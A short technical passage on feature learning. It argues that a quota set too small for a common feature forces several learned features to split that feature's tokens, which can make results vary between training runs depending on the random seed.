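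Quotas could also reduce agreement between training runs. If a quota is too small for a common feature, several learned features have to split its tokens, and the random seed may decide which tokens each one gets.
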